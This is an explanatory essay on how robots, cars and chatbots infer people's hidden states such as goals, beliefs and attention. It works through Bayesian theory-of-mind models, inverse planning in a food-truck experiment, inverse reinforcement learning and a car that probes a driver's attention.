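# How autonomous systems infer what people have not told them

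## What it means to infer a hidden state

A kitchen robot is helping someone with breakfast, and nobody has told it whether the person wants tea or coffee, so it doesn't know whether to fetch teabags or coffee beans. The robot cannot sense this preference directly, but it can make a decent guess using its camera, its microphone and some assumptions about how people behave in kitchens.

A hidden state is a fact about a person that a system cannot observe directly, such as a wish, a belief, an illness, an age or what the person is paying attention to. A system infers a hidden state by working out, from what it can observe, how probable each candidate is. Robots, cars and chatbots all do this now, with uneven success. Much of the mathematics comes from cognitive science, where researchers developed it to explain how people infer each other's mental states. In *Bayesian models of human action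 understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe treated a person's beliefs and desires as hidden variables that drive behaviour. They identified the main difficulty, which is that many combinations of beliefs and desires usually fit the same behaviour. For example, someone who fills a kettle may want tea, coffee or a hot-water bottle.

Psychologists call the human version of this skill theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives a computational account of it. Roboticists have since borrowed the term. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026), a set of design principles for humanlike robots, describes work in which the robot keeps updating its estimate of a person's goals and beliefs based on what they do. Hidden states also include non-mental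 facts such as age, so a machine that guesses someone's age from their spelling needs no theory of mind.

### The evidence

The kitchen robot's evidence is mostly the person's actions, such as filling the kettle, opening a cupboard and taking down a mug. The robot need not see an action happen if it can see a trace of it, such as a used teabag in the sink. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* deals with how people draw conclusions from traces. For example, a chewed pencil suggests that its owner was anxious, and an open door suggests that someone left in a hurry.

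Attention is another kind of evidence. Here it means where someone looks and for how long, both of which a camera can measure. If the person looks at the tea caddy for two seconds, that is some evidence, but whether they took in what they were looking at is a separate, hidden state.

Then there are queries, which can come from either the person or the robot. The person may ask whether there is any milk, and the robot can learn a little about the drink from the question. The robot may also ask the person outright. The word "query" covers both here because a person's question can reveal as much as their answer to a question from the machine.

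### Bayes' rule over breakfast

The prior is the probability that the system gives to a hidden state before it takes the evidence into account. The posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them, and its simplest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(action | tea) / P(action | coffee)

P(action | tea) is the probability of the action if the person wants tea. So the rule compares how probable the person's action would be under each candidate.

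Suppose the robot starts with no reason to favour either drink, so the prior odds of tea against coffee are 1:1. The person then fills the kettle. Coffee in this kitchen normally comes from a machine, and the robot's builder estimated that someone who wants tea fills the kettle with probability 0.8 and someone who wants coffee does so with probability 0.2. Filling the kettle is therefore four times as likely if the person wants tea, so the odds become 4:1 and the posterior probability of tea is 4/5, or 0.80.

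Next the person takes a large mug and leaves the small cups alone. The builder gave this a probability of 0.7 if the person wants tea and 0.3 if they want coffee. The posterior from the kettle serves as the prior for the mug, so the odds of tea go from 4:1 to 4 × 0.7/0.3, or about 9.3:1, which is a probability of 0.90. If all the numbers are right, then on about one such morning in ten the robot will still bring teabags to someone who wanted coffee.

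This multiplication is valid only if, once we know the drink, the use of the kettle gives no further information about the choice of mug. If the large mugs stand next to the kettle and everyone who fills it picks one up, the second action should hardly change the estimate. A model can account for this by letting the probability of each action depend on what has already happened.

*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) applies the tea calculation to a cooking task with thirty possible meals. The person and the robot take turns, one step each, and only the person knows the meal. Every meal starts with the same probability. After each human step, the update rule multiplies each meal's probability by the chance that someone cooking it would have taken that step at that point, then rescales the results so that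 they add up to one.

### Where the numbers come from

The figures 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3 make up the robot's behaviour model, which is its set of assumptions about how likely a person in a given hidden state is to take each action. The robot's builder supplied these figures, not the person at the counter.

In a household that makes coffee in a French press, coffee drinkers also need hot water, so filling the kettle has a probability of 0.8 under both drinks. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the same robot's probability for tea should stay at 0.50 after the kettle and rise only to 0.70 after the mug. If nobody corrects the behaviour model, the robot will reach 0.90 from the same movements. The prior can shift the answer just as far. For someone in the original household who drinks coffee nine mornings in ten, the odds of tea start at 1:9, and the kettle and the mug together raise its probability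 to only about 0.51.

A system can get its behaviour model in a few ways. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, noted that some earlier programs took the probabilities of actions as given and others estimated them from large collections of recorded behaviour. They instead derived the probabilities from the principle that people tend to pursue their goals efficiently, and reasoned backwards from the action to the goal (hence "inverse planning"). With such a principle, a system can predict behaviour even in a kitchen it has never seen.

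The cooking robot of Ghose and colleagues combines assumption with learning. For each meal, the researchers supplied a "policy bank", a collection of reasonable ways to cook it, and averaged over the bank to get the probability of each step. Many recipe steps can come in any order, which made the number of possible sequences too large for exact calculation. So they generated 300,000 valid sequences, 10,000 per recipe, and trained a neural network to estimate the probability of each meal from a sequence. On sequences held back from training, it picked the right meal 83.86% of the time. The researchers attributed the errors to overlap between recipes. Baker and colleagues had described similar overlap in a restaurant kitchen, where a cook sent for two raw eggs may be starting a frittata or a soufflé. Because the test sequences came from the same generator as the training ones, the 83.86% measures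 how well the network learned the researchers' model of cooking, not how well that model fits real cooks.

A behaviour model also needs a list of candidates. The thirty-meal robot received its list in advance, along with the assumption that nobody changes their mind halfway. The breakfast robot's list contains only tea and coffee. If the person wants cocoa, the robot will still divide all of its probability between those two drinks and may well assign tea a probability of 0.90. More evidence of the same kind won't correct this error.

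### When a question is worth asking

The robot could also ask the person what they want. Asking at every step would let it correct mistakes quickly, but would be maddening for the person. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes BALI, a cooking system that weighs the benefit of asking a question against the annoyance it causes. A language model proposes possible meals based on what the person has said and done, and adds or drops them as the cooking goes on, so BALI doesn't need a fixed list of meals.

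BALI measures its uncertainty as entropy, which is largest when all candidates are equally likely and zero when only one remains. In the tea example, entropy starts at 1 bit, then drops to 0.72 bits after the kettle and 0.46 after the mug. The system asks a question when its entropy exceeds the penalty for interrupting. This penalty is highest just after the last question and then declines, and it also grows with the number of candidates. If the penalty were 0.6 bits, the breakfast robot would ask at the start or after the kettle, but not after the mug. BALI chooses the question that should reduce entropy most on average over the possible answers. Asking "Warm or chilled?" would help it distinguish oatmeal from a yogurt parfait, but not from stew.

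Over 967 simulated meals, BALI's leading guess was right at 57.5% of the steps when it could not ask questions. When it could ask, at an average of about two questions per meal, this rose to 75.2% with a small language model and 78.9% with a larger one. However, the simulated cooks never made a mistake, and the test with real people consisted of three trials with members of the research group. The study did not measure whether ordinary cooks would think the added accuracy worth answering two questions per meal.

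The machine can also get an answer without asking, by doing something that provokes a revealing reaction. This is called a probing action.

### Reading signs without a theory of the person

Everything so far has relied on an account of why people do what they do. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, call this the model-based approach. The observer has a theory of how mental states cause actions and uses it to work backward from actions to mental states. They contrast it with a cue-based approach, which infers mental states directly from cues statistically associated with them. For example, if you reach for something, the observer infers that you want it. A cue-based breakfast robot would learn from a thousand recorded mornings, each labeled with the drink, that kettles and large mugs go with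 tea, without representing what anyone was trying to do.

The two approaches often agree, which makes them hard to tell apart. In the 2009 study, 16 people watched a dot travel through simple mazes towards one of three goals and rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. Predictions from a crude rule, that the dot is probably heading for whatever it last moved towards, correlated with their ratings at 0.96, compared with 0.97 for the best planning model.

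That near-tie hides a few revealing cases. In some mazes the wall had a gap in it, and the dot went around the wall anyway. A few steps later, its latest movement fit A and B equally well, and the crude rule scored them about the same. The human observers rated A nearly twice as likely as B. They seem to have reasoned that a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. An observer can draw that inference from the step the dot did not take only with some idea of how a dot heading for B would have moved.

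This is a good argument for models, with two reservations. The correlations measure agreement with human observers, so they are evidence of how people judge goals, but little evidence of who judges them correctly. The crude rule was also a simplified version of the planning model, one in which the goal may change after every step. Baker and colleagues did not compare their model with a system that had learnt its associations from a lot of data, and such a system might have learnt to make the same inference from the gap. The work on indirect traces did find that a model which reconstructs a person's actions matched human judgements better than a cue-based account, but that account was also simple.

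The choice between a model and learnt cues depends on what the builder knows. Most people could write down roughly why a tea drinker fills a kettle, but hardly anyone could write down how an early illness changes the way a person types, so a learnt association may be the only option there. Learnt associations are harder to update when circumstances change. If the coffee machine goes away for repair, the builder of a model-based robot can correct one probability, whereas the cue-based robot has to be retrained on a new set of mornings. Some systems combine the two approaches. The neural network in the thirty-meal kitchen infers meals directly from actions, as a cue-based system does, but a model generated all of its training examples.

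### In what sense the machine knows

It is natural to say that the robot "knows" the person wants tea, but computer scientists have argued about this kind of language for decades. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that ascribing beliefs or wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what we know about the machine's state.

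On one view, it is correct to say that a machine knows a fact if its memory contains a sentence stating that fact, or sentences that logically imply it. *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (Rosenschein, 1985) contrasts this with the view that knowledge is a relation between the state of the machine and the state of its surroundings over time. The second view suits today's systems better, because a neural network can work out what the meal is without containing the words "she is making stew" anywhere.

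In the sense used here, a machine infers something about a person when it carries information about that person that changes what it does. If the person had wanted coffee, the robot's internal number would probably have been different, and a different number would have led the robot to fetch the beans. "Infers" is a safer word than "knows" for a probability of 0.90. Neither word implies that the robot understands what tea is or that it is conscious. Those questions remain open, but the calculation is the same whatever the answers are.

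### Inferring, storing, acting, disclosing

A system can do several things with an inference. The breakfast robot can discard its 0.90 estimate after the meal, or keep it. If it keeps its estimates for a month, it has a record of the person's habits, which is the start of a user model. It can also act on the inference by fetching the teabags without saying anything, or disclose it by saying, "You seem to want tea."

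Real designs separate these four. Liu and colleagues assign inference and intervention to different layers of their framework and discuss memory under privacy, where they ask what a robot may remember and what it must forget. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a robot that keeps its own record of where objects are, along with an estimate of where the person believes they are. If the two differ by more than a set distance, the robot lists the object as one the person is wrong about. A language model then picks out the objects that matter for the task, and the robot mentions only those, even though it has inferred the person's other mistakes too.

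A system can also disclose an inference indirectly. In an example that Ghose and colleagues give for BALI, a person asks for a quick Italian dinner and puts pasta in the pot, and the robot asks, "Do you want red or white sauce?" By asking, the robot also tells the person that it has already concluded the meal is pasta.

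## Beliefs and desires read from a walk: the food-truck experiment

A hungry student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Three trucks visit the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. From the door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building until he can see the far spot, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

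People who watch this tend to conclude that he wanted Mexican food, thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building, and likes Korean food better than Lebanese. Baker and colleagues built their 2017 study around walks like this one. The Mexican truck never appears in the scene, so a rule that people want whatever they walk towards cannot produce the right answer. The observer has to infer the belief and the desire together, because going to look makes sense only if he wants Mexican food and thinks the truck might be there.

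The model uses inverse planning to infer a person's beliefs, as well as their goals, from their walk. This requires an account of how a sensible person with given beliefs and desires would walk.

### From what he sees to where he goes

The student has to plan without knowing everything about his surroundings, a problem computer scientists call a partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means he sees only part of the campus, and "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and his next action. Engineers use this mathematics to decide what a robot should do under uncertainty, and Baker and colleagues used it to describe a person.

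The model first computes what the walker could see in every direction from each position on the map, with buildings blocking the view. It assumes that he notices everything in view. At the office door, he sees the Korean truck but not the far spot.

He sets out with some probability that the far spot holds the Lebanese truck, some that it holds the Mexican truck, and some that it is empty. As he walks, he updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule based on what he sees. Once he rounds the corner and sees the Lebanese truck, the probabilities of the other two possibilities drop to zero.

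The next part of the model is planning. Each truck has a utility, a number for how much the walker would enjoy eating there, and each step subtracts a small fixed amount. The detour is worthwhile only if the chance of a better lunch outweighs the extra steps. This explains why he goes to look without adding a separate goal of finding things out.

Finally, the model allows for imperfect choices. It picks each action with a probability that depends on the action's value, meaning the utility he can expect from it after costs:

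P(action) = exp(β × value of that action) / sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

This formula is called the softmax rule. Its rationality parameter, β, determines how reliably the person chooses the better action. At β = 0 he chooses at random, and as β grows he becomes almost certain to take the best action.

The observer runs all of this backwards. For a single action, Baker and colleagues write the inference as their equation (1):

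Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

The left side is the posterior probability of an explanation, given the action A. An explanation consists of the student's beliefs B (B₀ before he looks and B₁ afterwards), his desires D, his perceptions P, and the situation S. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer has to rescale the results to add up to one.

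On the right, Pr(B₀, D, S) is the prior for the starting belief, the desires and the situation. Baker and colleagues spread it almost evenly over the candidate beliefs and desires. Pr(P | S) is the probability that he would see P in situation S, and comes from the line of sight. Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) is the belief update. Pr(A | B₁, D) is the probability that someone with that belief and those desires would take that action, and comes from the planning and the softmax rule. It corresponds to the 0.8 and 0.2 for the kettle, which the breakfast robot's builder typed in, but here the model calculates it. For a complete walk, the model repeats the computation at every step, holding the desires fixed and letting the beliefs change.

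### The detour in numbers

Suppose the observer considers only two possibilities, that the student's favourite food is Mexican or Korean, and gives each a prior of 0.50. Going straight to the Korean truck has a value of 0. Going round the building is worth +2 if he prefers Mexican and −2 if he prefers Korean, because then he would be walking away from the lunch he wants.

At β = 1, a student who prefers Mexican goes round with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and one who prefers Korean does so with probability 0.12. Seeing him go round gives a posterior of 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88 for Mexican. At β = 0.5 the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27, and the posterior is only 0.73. The same detour is weaker evidence about a careless walker because he is more likely to make it even if he prefers Korean.

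Turning back adds information. Suppose the observer also considers Lebanese as a possible favourite, with equal priors for all three. A student who loves Lebanese food has as much reason to check the far spot as one who loves Mexican food, so at β = 1 the detour leaves Mexican and Lebanese with probabilities of 0.47 each and Korean with 0.06. Then the student sees the Lebanese truck and turns back. If turning back is worth −2 to someone who prefers Lebanese and +2 to everyone else, the probability of Mexican rises to 0.79 and the other two end at about 0.11 each.

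So far the example has assumed what he believes, but the detour is worth +2 only if he expects to find the Mexican truck. The next table uses two possible favourites again and pairs each with two possible beliefs. Each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 0.25, and β is 1.

| Favourite | Thinks the far spot holds | Value of going round | Chance of going round | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
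| Mexican | the Mexican truck | +2 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Mexican | nothing | −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Korean | the Mexican truck | −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Korean | nothing | −2 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The probability that the student prefers Mexican food rises from 0.50 to 0.81, and so does the probability that he expected the Mexican truck. The two conclusions depend on each other. If a friend tells the observer that the student prefers Korean food, the probability that he expected the Mexican truck falls back to 0.50, because the detour is then unrelated to what he hoped to find.

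### How closely the model matched its observers

In the first experiment, people watched short animations of a triangle moving across a grid. They rated on seven-point scales how much the walker liked each truck and what he had believed about the far spot before he set out. The researchers analysed answers from 16 of the 17 participants, excluding one who had not understood the instructions. They generated 78 walks by varying the trucks, buildings, starting point and path, and analysed the 73 that made sense for a rational walker. The study therefore provides little evidence about how people interpret a walk that looks irrational.

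Across the 73 walks, the model's predictions correlated with the average human ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. Baker and colleagues also tested two weakened versions of the model and a simple heuristic that predicts ratings directly from movement towards or away from each truck.

| Model | Correlation for desires | Correlation for beliefs |
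|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Walker always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The weakened versions of the model show which parts matter. In one, the walker already knows where every truck is, so he has no reason to look behind a building and then turn back. In another, walking takes no effort, so a detour reveals very little about what he hoped to find.

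The heuristic poses a bigger problem for the theory because it predicted belief ratings as well as the full model did, even though it contains no beliefs or desires, only ten weights fitted to the participants' ratings. Baker and colleagues point out that most of its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation inside them. It could roughly separate walks that suggested a belief from walks that didn't, but it captured few of the gradations in between.

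The 0.91 for desires mostly reflects differences between seven types of walk, such as going straight to the near truck or checking the far spot and coming back. Within a type, the model's predictions about desires had almost no relation to people's ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07), compared with 0.28 for beliefs. Ratings of desire hardly varied within a type, so there was little variation for the model to predict. The experiment supports the model's account of which types of walk suggest which desires, but not its exact calculations from distance.

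A second experiment, with 176 people online, gives better evidence against the heuristic. Participants knew the walker's preferences (Afghan food over Burmese, and Burmese over Colombian) but could not see where the carts were. Either of the two carts he liked most might be closed. In one walk he sees the north spot, goes to look at the west spot, and returns to eat at the north one. Participants overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart in the west, which means the Afghan cart was closed. The full model gave the same answer. Over all the walks, its correlation with participants' judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the heuristic, even though the heuristic had 48 fitted weights.

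Like the correlations in the 2009 maze study, these figures measure agreement with human observers, not accuracy. The walker was a triangle on a grid with no real preferences, so there was no right answer to compare with. The researchers also chose the value of β that best fitted the participants' ratings, which was 2.5 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second. It therefore describes how reliable people assume a walker to be, which may differ from how reliable walkers are. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may credit others with too much rationality. They suggest that walking to food is an old and simple enough task for people to plan it well, in which case the inferences would often be true. Testing that would require watching real students walk to real trucks and asking them afterwards what they had been hoping for.

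### The same walk with the opposite wish

Inverse reinforcement learning, a closely related engineering method, uses a person's behaviour to estimate their reward function, a score for how good each action is in each situation. A robot can then pursue the same reward in places where it has never seen the person act. An old difficulty is that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this difficulty becomes much worse when the observer does not know how rational the person is.

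Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a reward function R and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further watching cannot help. Even then, very different combinations of reward function and planner fit the behaviour.

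Three different combinations of reward and planner would each lead the student to walk round the building and come back. He may want Mexican food and act sensibly. He may have the opposite reward, −R, and a planner that reliably chooses the worst action by his own standards. Or he may have no preference and a planner that produces this walk whatever the reward is.

This is because the softmax rule contains β and the value only as a product, so reversing the sign of both leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. A student who prefers Korean and has β = −1 goes round the building with probability 0.88, just like one who prefers Mexican and has β = 1. An observer who thought the two values of β equally likely would still give Mexican a probability of 0.50, however many detours they saw. The earlier answer of 0.88 depended on assuming that β was positive.

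Preferring the simplest explanation would not let the observer rule out the reversed explanation or the one with no preference. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. The explanation with no preference is among the simplest, since its program needs little beyond a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of a human being would probably be longer, because it has to specify biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay. It would have to say, for example, why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the reversed and no-preference explanations for any reasonable programming language,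 but they only conjecture that the true account is more complex.

Whether a machine needs to choose between these explanations depends on its task. All three versions of the student will take the same route tomorrow, so a delivery robot that only has to keep out of his way doesn't need to choose. A robot that fetches his lunch does, and the reversed explanation would lead it to bring him the food he likes least. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) takes a similar approach to artificial agents. Several accounts of how an agent represents its world may fit its behaviour, and the paper examines which actions remain possible under those accounts, including when the surroundings change, without trying to identify the correct one.

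### How much an assumption about error can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann think the problem may be solvable. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they include a view of what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They suggest looking for a minimal set of these assumptions and learning the rest from data.

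Even a weak assumption about β can support nearly the same inference. If the observer of the detour gives β = 1 a probability of 0.95 and β = −1 a probability of 0.05, the posterior for Mexican is 0.84, not far below the original 0.88. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if a researcher assumes softmax choice and knows how actions change the world, behaviour determines the reward except for two kinds of change. The first affects only choices that the person never makes. The second, called potential shaping, adds reward in one place and takes it back later, so that the total for every route from the same starting point changes by the same amount on average and the better route remains better.

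Softmax choice may describe people badly, because it treats errors as random slips that become rarer the more a person stands to lose by them, whereas many human errors are systematic. Suppose the Mexican truck stopped coming last term, and the student still goes round the building every day out of habit. A robot that uses the softmax rule will grow more and more confident that he expects to find it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues which found that repeated errors of this kind can distort the inference. Evans and colleagues added particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, to the candidates and inferred them together with the preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) deals with people whose foresight varies with the situation, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*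 (2026) works with a set of feasible rewards instead of a single answer.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that the softmax rule is the same formula as the logit model of choice in economics. Economists interpret it differently, however. In their model, a person always takes the best option, and his choices look random only because the observer cannot see some of his reasons. For example, the student may have gone around the building to wave to a friend. Both interpretations give the same probabilities, so watching him will not reveal whether an unexpected detour was a mistake or had a private reason. The difference would matter to a robot deciding whether to correct him.

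The method still works well for narrow purposes. Rawat and Rust believe its largest published application is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies here too, since the same trips could come from drivers who like traffic jams but are bad at finding them, but people designing a route planner can reasonably dismiss that explanation. The objection matters more where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. If someone keeps buying lottery tickets, a machine cannot determine from the purchases alone whether he enjoys the game or misjudges the odds.

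### Robots that keep track of a partner's beliefs

*Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025) adapts the food-truck model for a robot that works with a person. The task is to tidy away a ball and a teddy bear in a simulated room. The person tells the robot which toy to fetch first. Then fog covers the room and the toys change places, so the person has a false belief about where each toy is. When the robot arrives and finds the wrong toy, it says that someone seems to have moved the toys and asks whether to pick this one up or try the other place.

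The robot infers what the person believes from their reply. In one demonstration, the person wants the ball and sends the robot to the other location, and the model then estimates that the person knows about the swap. In the other, the person tells the robot to pick up the toy in front of it, and the model continues to treat the person as mistaken until the robot is visibly holding the bear. That interpretation is reasonable, but someone who had understood and no longer cared about the order would give the same answer. These two demonstrations were the only test of the belief tracking, so they don't give an error rate.

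The larger part of the study was an online experiment on how people perceived the robot. Each of the 110 participants dealt with one of four versions. They rated the two versions that mentioned the swap as more transparent than the two that did not. Considering the person's wishes as well as their beliefs brought no significant improvement over considering beliefs alone. The researchers had also expected people to trust the most transparent robot most, but the results did not confirm this. Since the robot spoke from a script in every version, the ratings show that people like to hear when something has moved, but not that the robot had correctly worked out what anyone believed.

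The household robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* tracks where a person thinks things are. It uses only half of the food-truck model, because it infers the person's beliefs from what they could have seen but does not infer their desires from their actions. It estimates gaze direction from the hips and shoulders, since head position is unreliable across a room. It then draws straight lines from the person to nearby objects and assumes the person has seen every object not hidden by a wall. When the person goes out of view, the robot fills in a plausible path between the last two sightings and assumes the person saw whatever was visible along it.

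The researchers tested this in a simulated house where children had held a party and moved most of the objects. A parent comes home and walks through the rooms for about a minute while the robot follows. The robot's estimates of where the parent believed each object to be were off by about 0.36 metres on average. A good part of this error came from the simulator, which produced an error of nearly 0.25 metres even when nothing had moved.

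However, the simulated parent noticed everything in view and updated their memory by the same rules as the robot, whereas real people can look straight at their keys and fail to see them. The researchers also demonstrated the system on a physical robot but gave no accuracy figures for it. Choosing what to mention was harder than tracking it. With the most precise prompt tested, 77 per cent of the objects the language model selected were relevant to the person's task, but it left out 59 per cent of the relevant ones.

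### Does a robot need to decode a mind at all?

Malte Jung, a researcher in human-robot interaction, thinks robotics relies too heavily on this approach. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) disputes three assumptions behind it: that the meaning of visible behaviour comes from a hidden inner state, that understanding someone requires inferring that state, and that a passive observer has all the information needed to infer it.

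Jung gives the example of a person in a hallway who raises a hand and moves it from side to side. On the usual account, you recognise a wave, infer that the person intends to greet you, and wave back. Jung draws instead on ethnomethodology, the study of how people make their actions understandable to one another. On his account, the gesture is only a potential greeting until you respond to it as one. He wants robots that are good at starting an exchange, keeping it going and repairing it when it goes wrong. He predicts that robots built on theory of mind will reach a plateau in the social situations they can handle, though he does not dismiss the approach.

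The food-truck walk fits this account poorly. The student is not interacting with anyone, so nobody's response settles why he turned back. The best explanation involves a truck that he expected but did not find, and that existed only in his belief. Jung could accept this, since he allows that theory of mind explains some situations.

Jung's examples of machines that manage without inferring internal states are more doubtful. One is a 2016 system for autonomous cars by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues, which he describes as modelling social dynamics instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same work as inverse reinforcement learning, in which the car learns a human driver's reward function to predict the driver's next action. A reward function is a hidden state in the sense used here. If their description is right, the car takes part in the interaction, as Jung recommends, and also infers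 what the driver wants.

Jung's other example is large language models, which he says produce sensible replies merely by predicting what is plausible, without inferring mental states. But knowing that their task is prediction doesn't tell us what they compute to perform it, and estimating what the user believes might well help.

His objection to the passive onlooker is much stronger. Observers of the triangle could never ask it anything, and a machine designed only to watch would lose its best source of evidence. The toy-tidying robot could ask its partner whether they would still want the bear instead of inferring it from a distance. Sometimes the hidden state may not even exist yet. When two people reach a narrow doorway together and both hesitate, neither has decided who will go first until one of them moves. A robot that assigns probabilities to the other person's intention at that moment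 may be estimating something that its own next step will help to create.

Only experiments can show whether robots built around inference will reach a plateau, and Jung reports none that compares the two designs on the same task. The designs may also be easier to combine than his contrast suggests. He wants a robot to use every action as a probe as well, and to learn from how people respond. A Bayesian robot can do that too, by choosing probing actions and adding each response to its equation as another observation.

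## Testing a driver's attention by moving the car

An autonomous car needs to move into the next lane, but another car is driving alongside it. An attentive driver would probably react in time, but one playing with a phone may not notice until the cars touch. The autonomous car can measure the other car's position and speed, but not its driver's attention, which is a hidden state. On a quiet road, attentive and distracted drivers can look much the same from outside.

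Human drivers sometimes check whether another driver is paying attention by edging towards that driver's lane and watching how the other car responds. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) presents a planning method that lets an autonomous car do the same. Unlike the observer in the food-truck example, who could only watch the student, this car can take a probing action to provoke a reaction.

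### Choosing the most revealing move

The car starts with a probability for each hidden state, here "attentive" and "distracted", and updates it after every reaction:

new belief(φ) ∝ old belief(φ) × P(reaction | traffic, car's move, φ)

Here φ is the driver's hidden state. The formula is Bayes' rule again, except that the probability of the reaction also depends on what the car has just done. The car can therefore look for a move that the two kinds of driver should react to very differently.

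Sadigh and colleagues compare the car's possible moves by their information gain, the expected fall in entropy. Suppose the car assigns a probability of 0.50 to each of the driver's two possible states, so the entropy is 1 bit. The car can either cruise in its own lane or nudge towards the other lane.

| Move | Chance that an attentive driver slows | Chance that a distracted driver slows | P(attentive) if the driver slows | P(attentive) if not | Information gain |
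|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.007 bits |
| Nudge | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.40 bits |

After a nudge, the other car slows with probability 0.55, the average of 0.9 and 0.2. If it does, the autonomous car has 0.68 bits of uncertainty left about the driver's attention. The other car doesn't slow with probability 0.45, in which case 0.50 bits remain. The weighted average is 0.60 bits, so the nudge reduces the initial uncertainty of 1 bit by 0.40 bits on average. If the autonomous car cruises instead, about 0.99 bits remain whatever the driver does.

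### What the car assumes about drivers

The chances that a driver will slow have to come from a behaviour model. Sadigh and colleagues applied inverse reinforcement learning to recordings of simulated driving to estimate how much weight a generic driver gives to speed, lane position and distance from other cars. They then adjusted the weights by hand so that the distracted driver cares less about avoiding collisions than the attentive one. As in the food-truck model, reactions that serve the driver's aims less well are exponentially less likely.

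To keep the planning fast, they also assumed that the driver knows the car's next few moves and responds in the best way. The model therefore represents a distracted driver as someone who sees the nudge coming but cares little about avoiding a crash. A person absorbed in a phone game does not see it coming, and may brake hard on looking up. The model could also misclassify a stubborn driver as distracted, because someone who sees the nudge and refuses to give way will hold her speed too.

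### Weighing information against safety

If information were the car's only objective, the most revealing move might be a near-collision. Sadigh and colleagues therefore add a term for the car's own goal, which includes avoiding collisions:

value of a move = information gain + λ × goal reward

The number λ sets how much the goal counts, and the researchers chose it by experiment. Suppose that λ is 1, that cruising carries no penalty, and that the risk in a nudge carries a penalty of 0.1 if the driver is attentive and 0.6 if she is distracted. If both are equally likely, the expected penalty is 0.35, so the nudge scores 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05. Cruising scores 0.007, so the car nudges.

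If the other car slows, the probability that its driver is attentive rises to 0.82. A second nudge would gain 0.26 bits against a penalty of 0.19, so the autonomous car nudges again. If the other car holds its speed, the probability falls to 0.11. A second nudge would gain 0.16 bits against a penalty of 0.54, so the autonomous car backs off. With λ at 2, even the first nudge scores −0.30, so the autonomous car stays in its lane and does not test the driver. Because safety is a penalty in this sum, a large enough gain in information can outweigh it.

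*Situation-Aware Interactive MPC Switching for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls a reward of this kind the explicit approach to probing. It also describes an implicit approach, in which the planner has no separate reward for information. The planner takes into account that its beliefs will have changed by the time it makes its later moves, so it probes when the expected benefit of the knowledge outweighs the loss from probing. In an example from *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026), a car on a slip road speeds up to see whether a driver on the main road will yield, accepting a small loss at first so that it can make a better-informed decision about when to merge.

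### Three scenarios and eight drivers

Sadigh and colleagues tested their method in three situations. In the first, the car nudges into the lane of a driver on the highway. An attentive driver slows down or speeds up to avoid it, while a distracted one may keep the same speed. In the second, the car brakes in front of a driver who is following it. In the third, it inches into an intersection to test whether the other driver slows down. They compared this method with a passive car that was optimised only to avoid collisions and updated its estimate of the driver's attention from whatever observations it happened to get.

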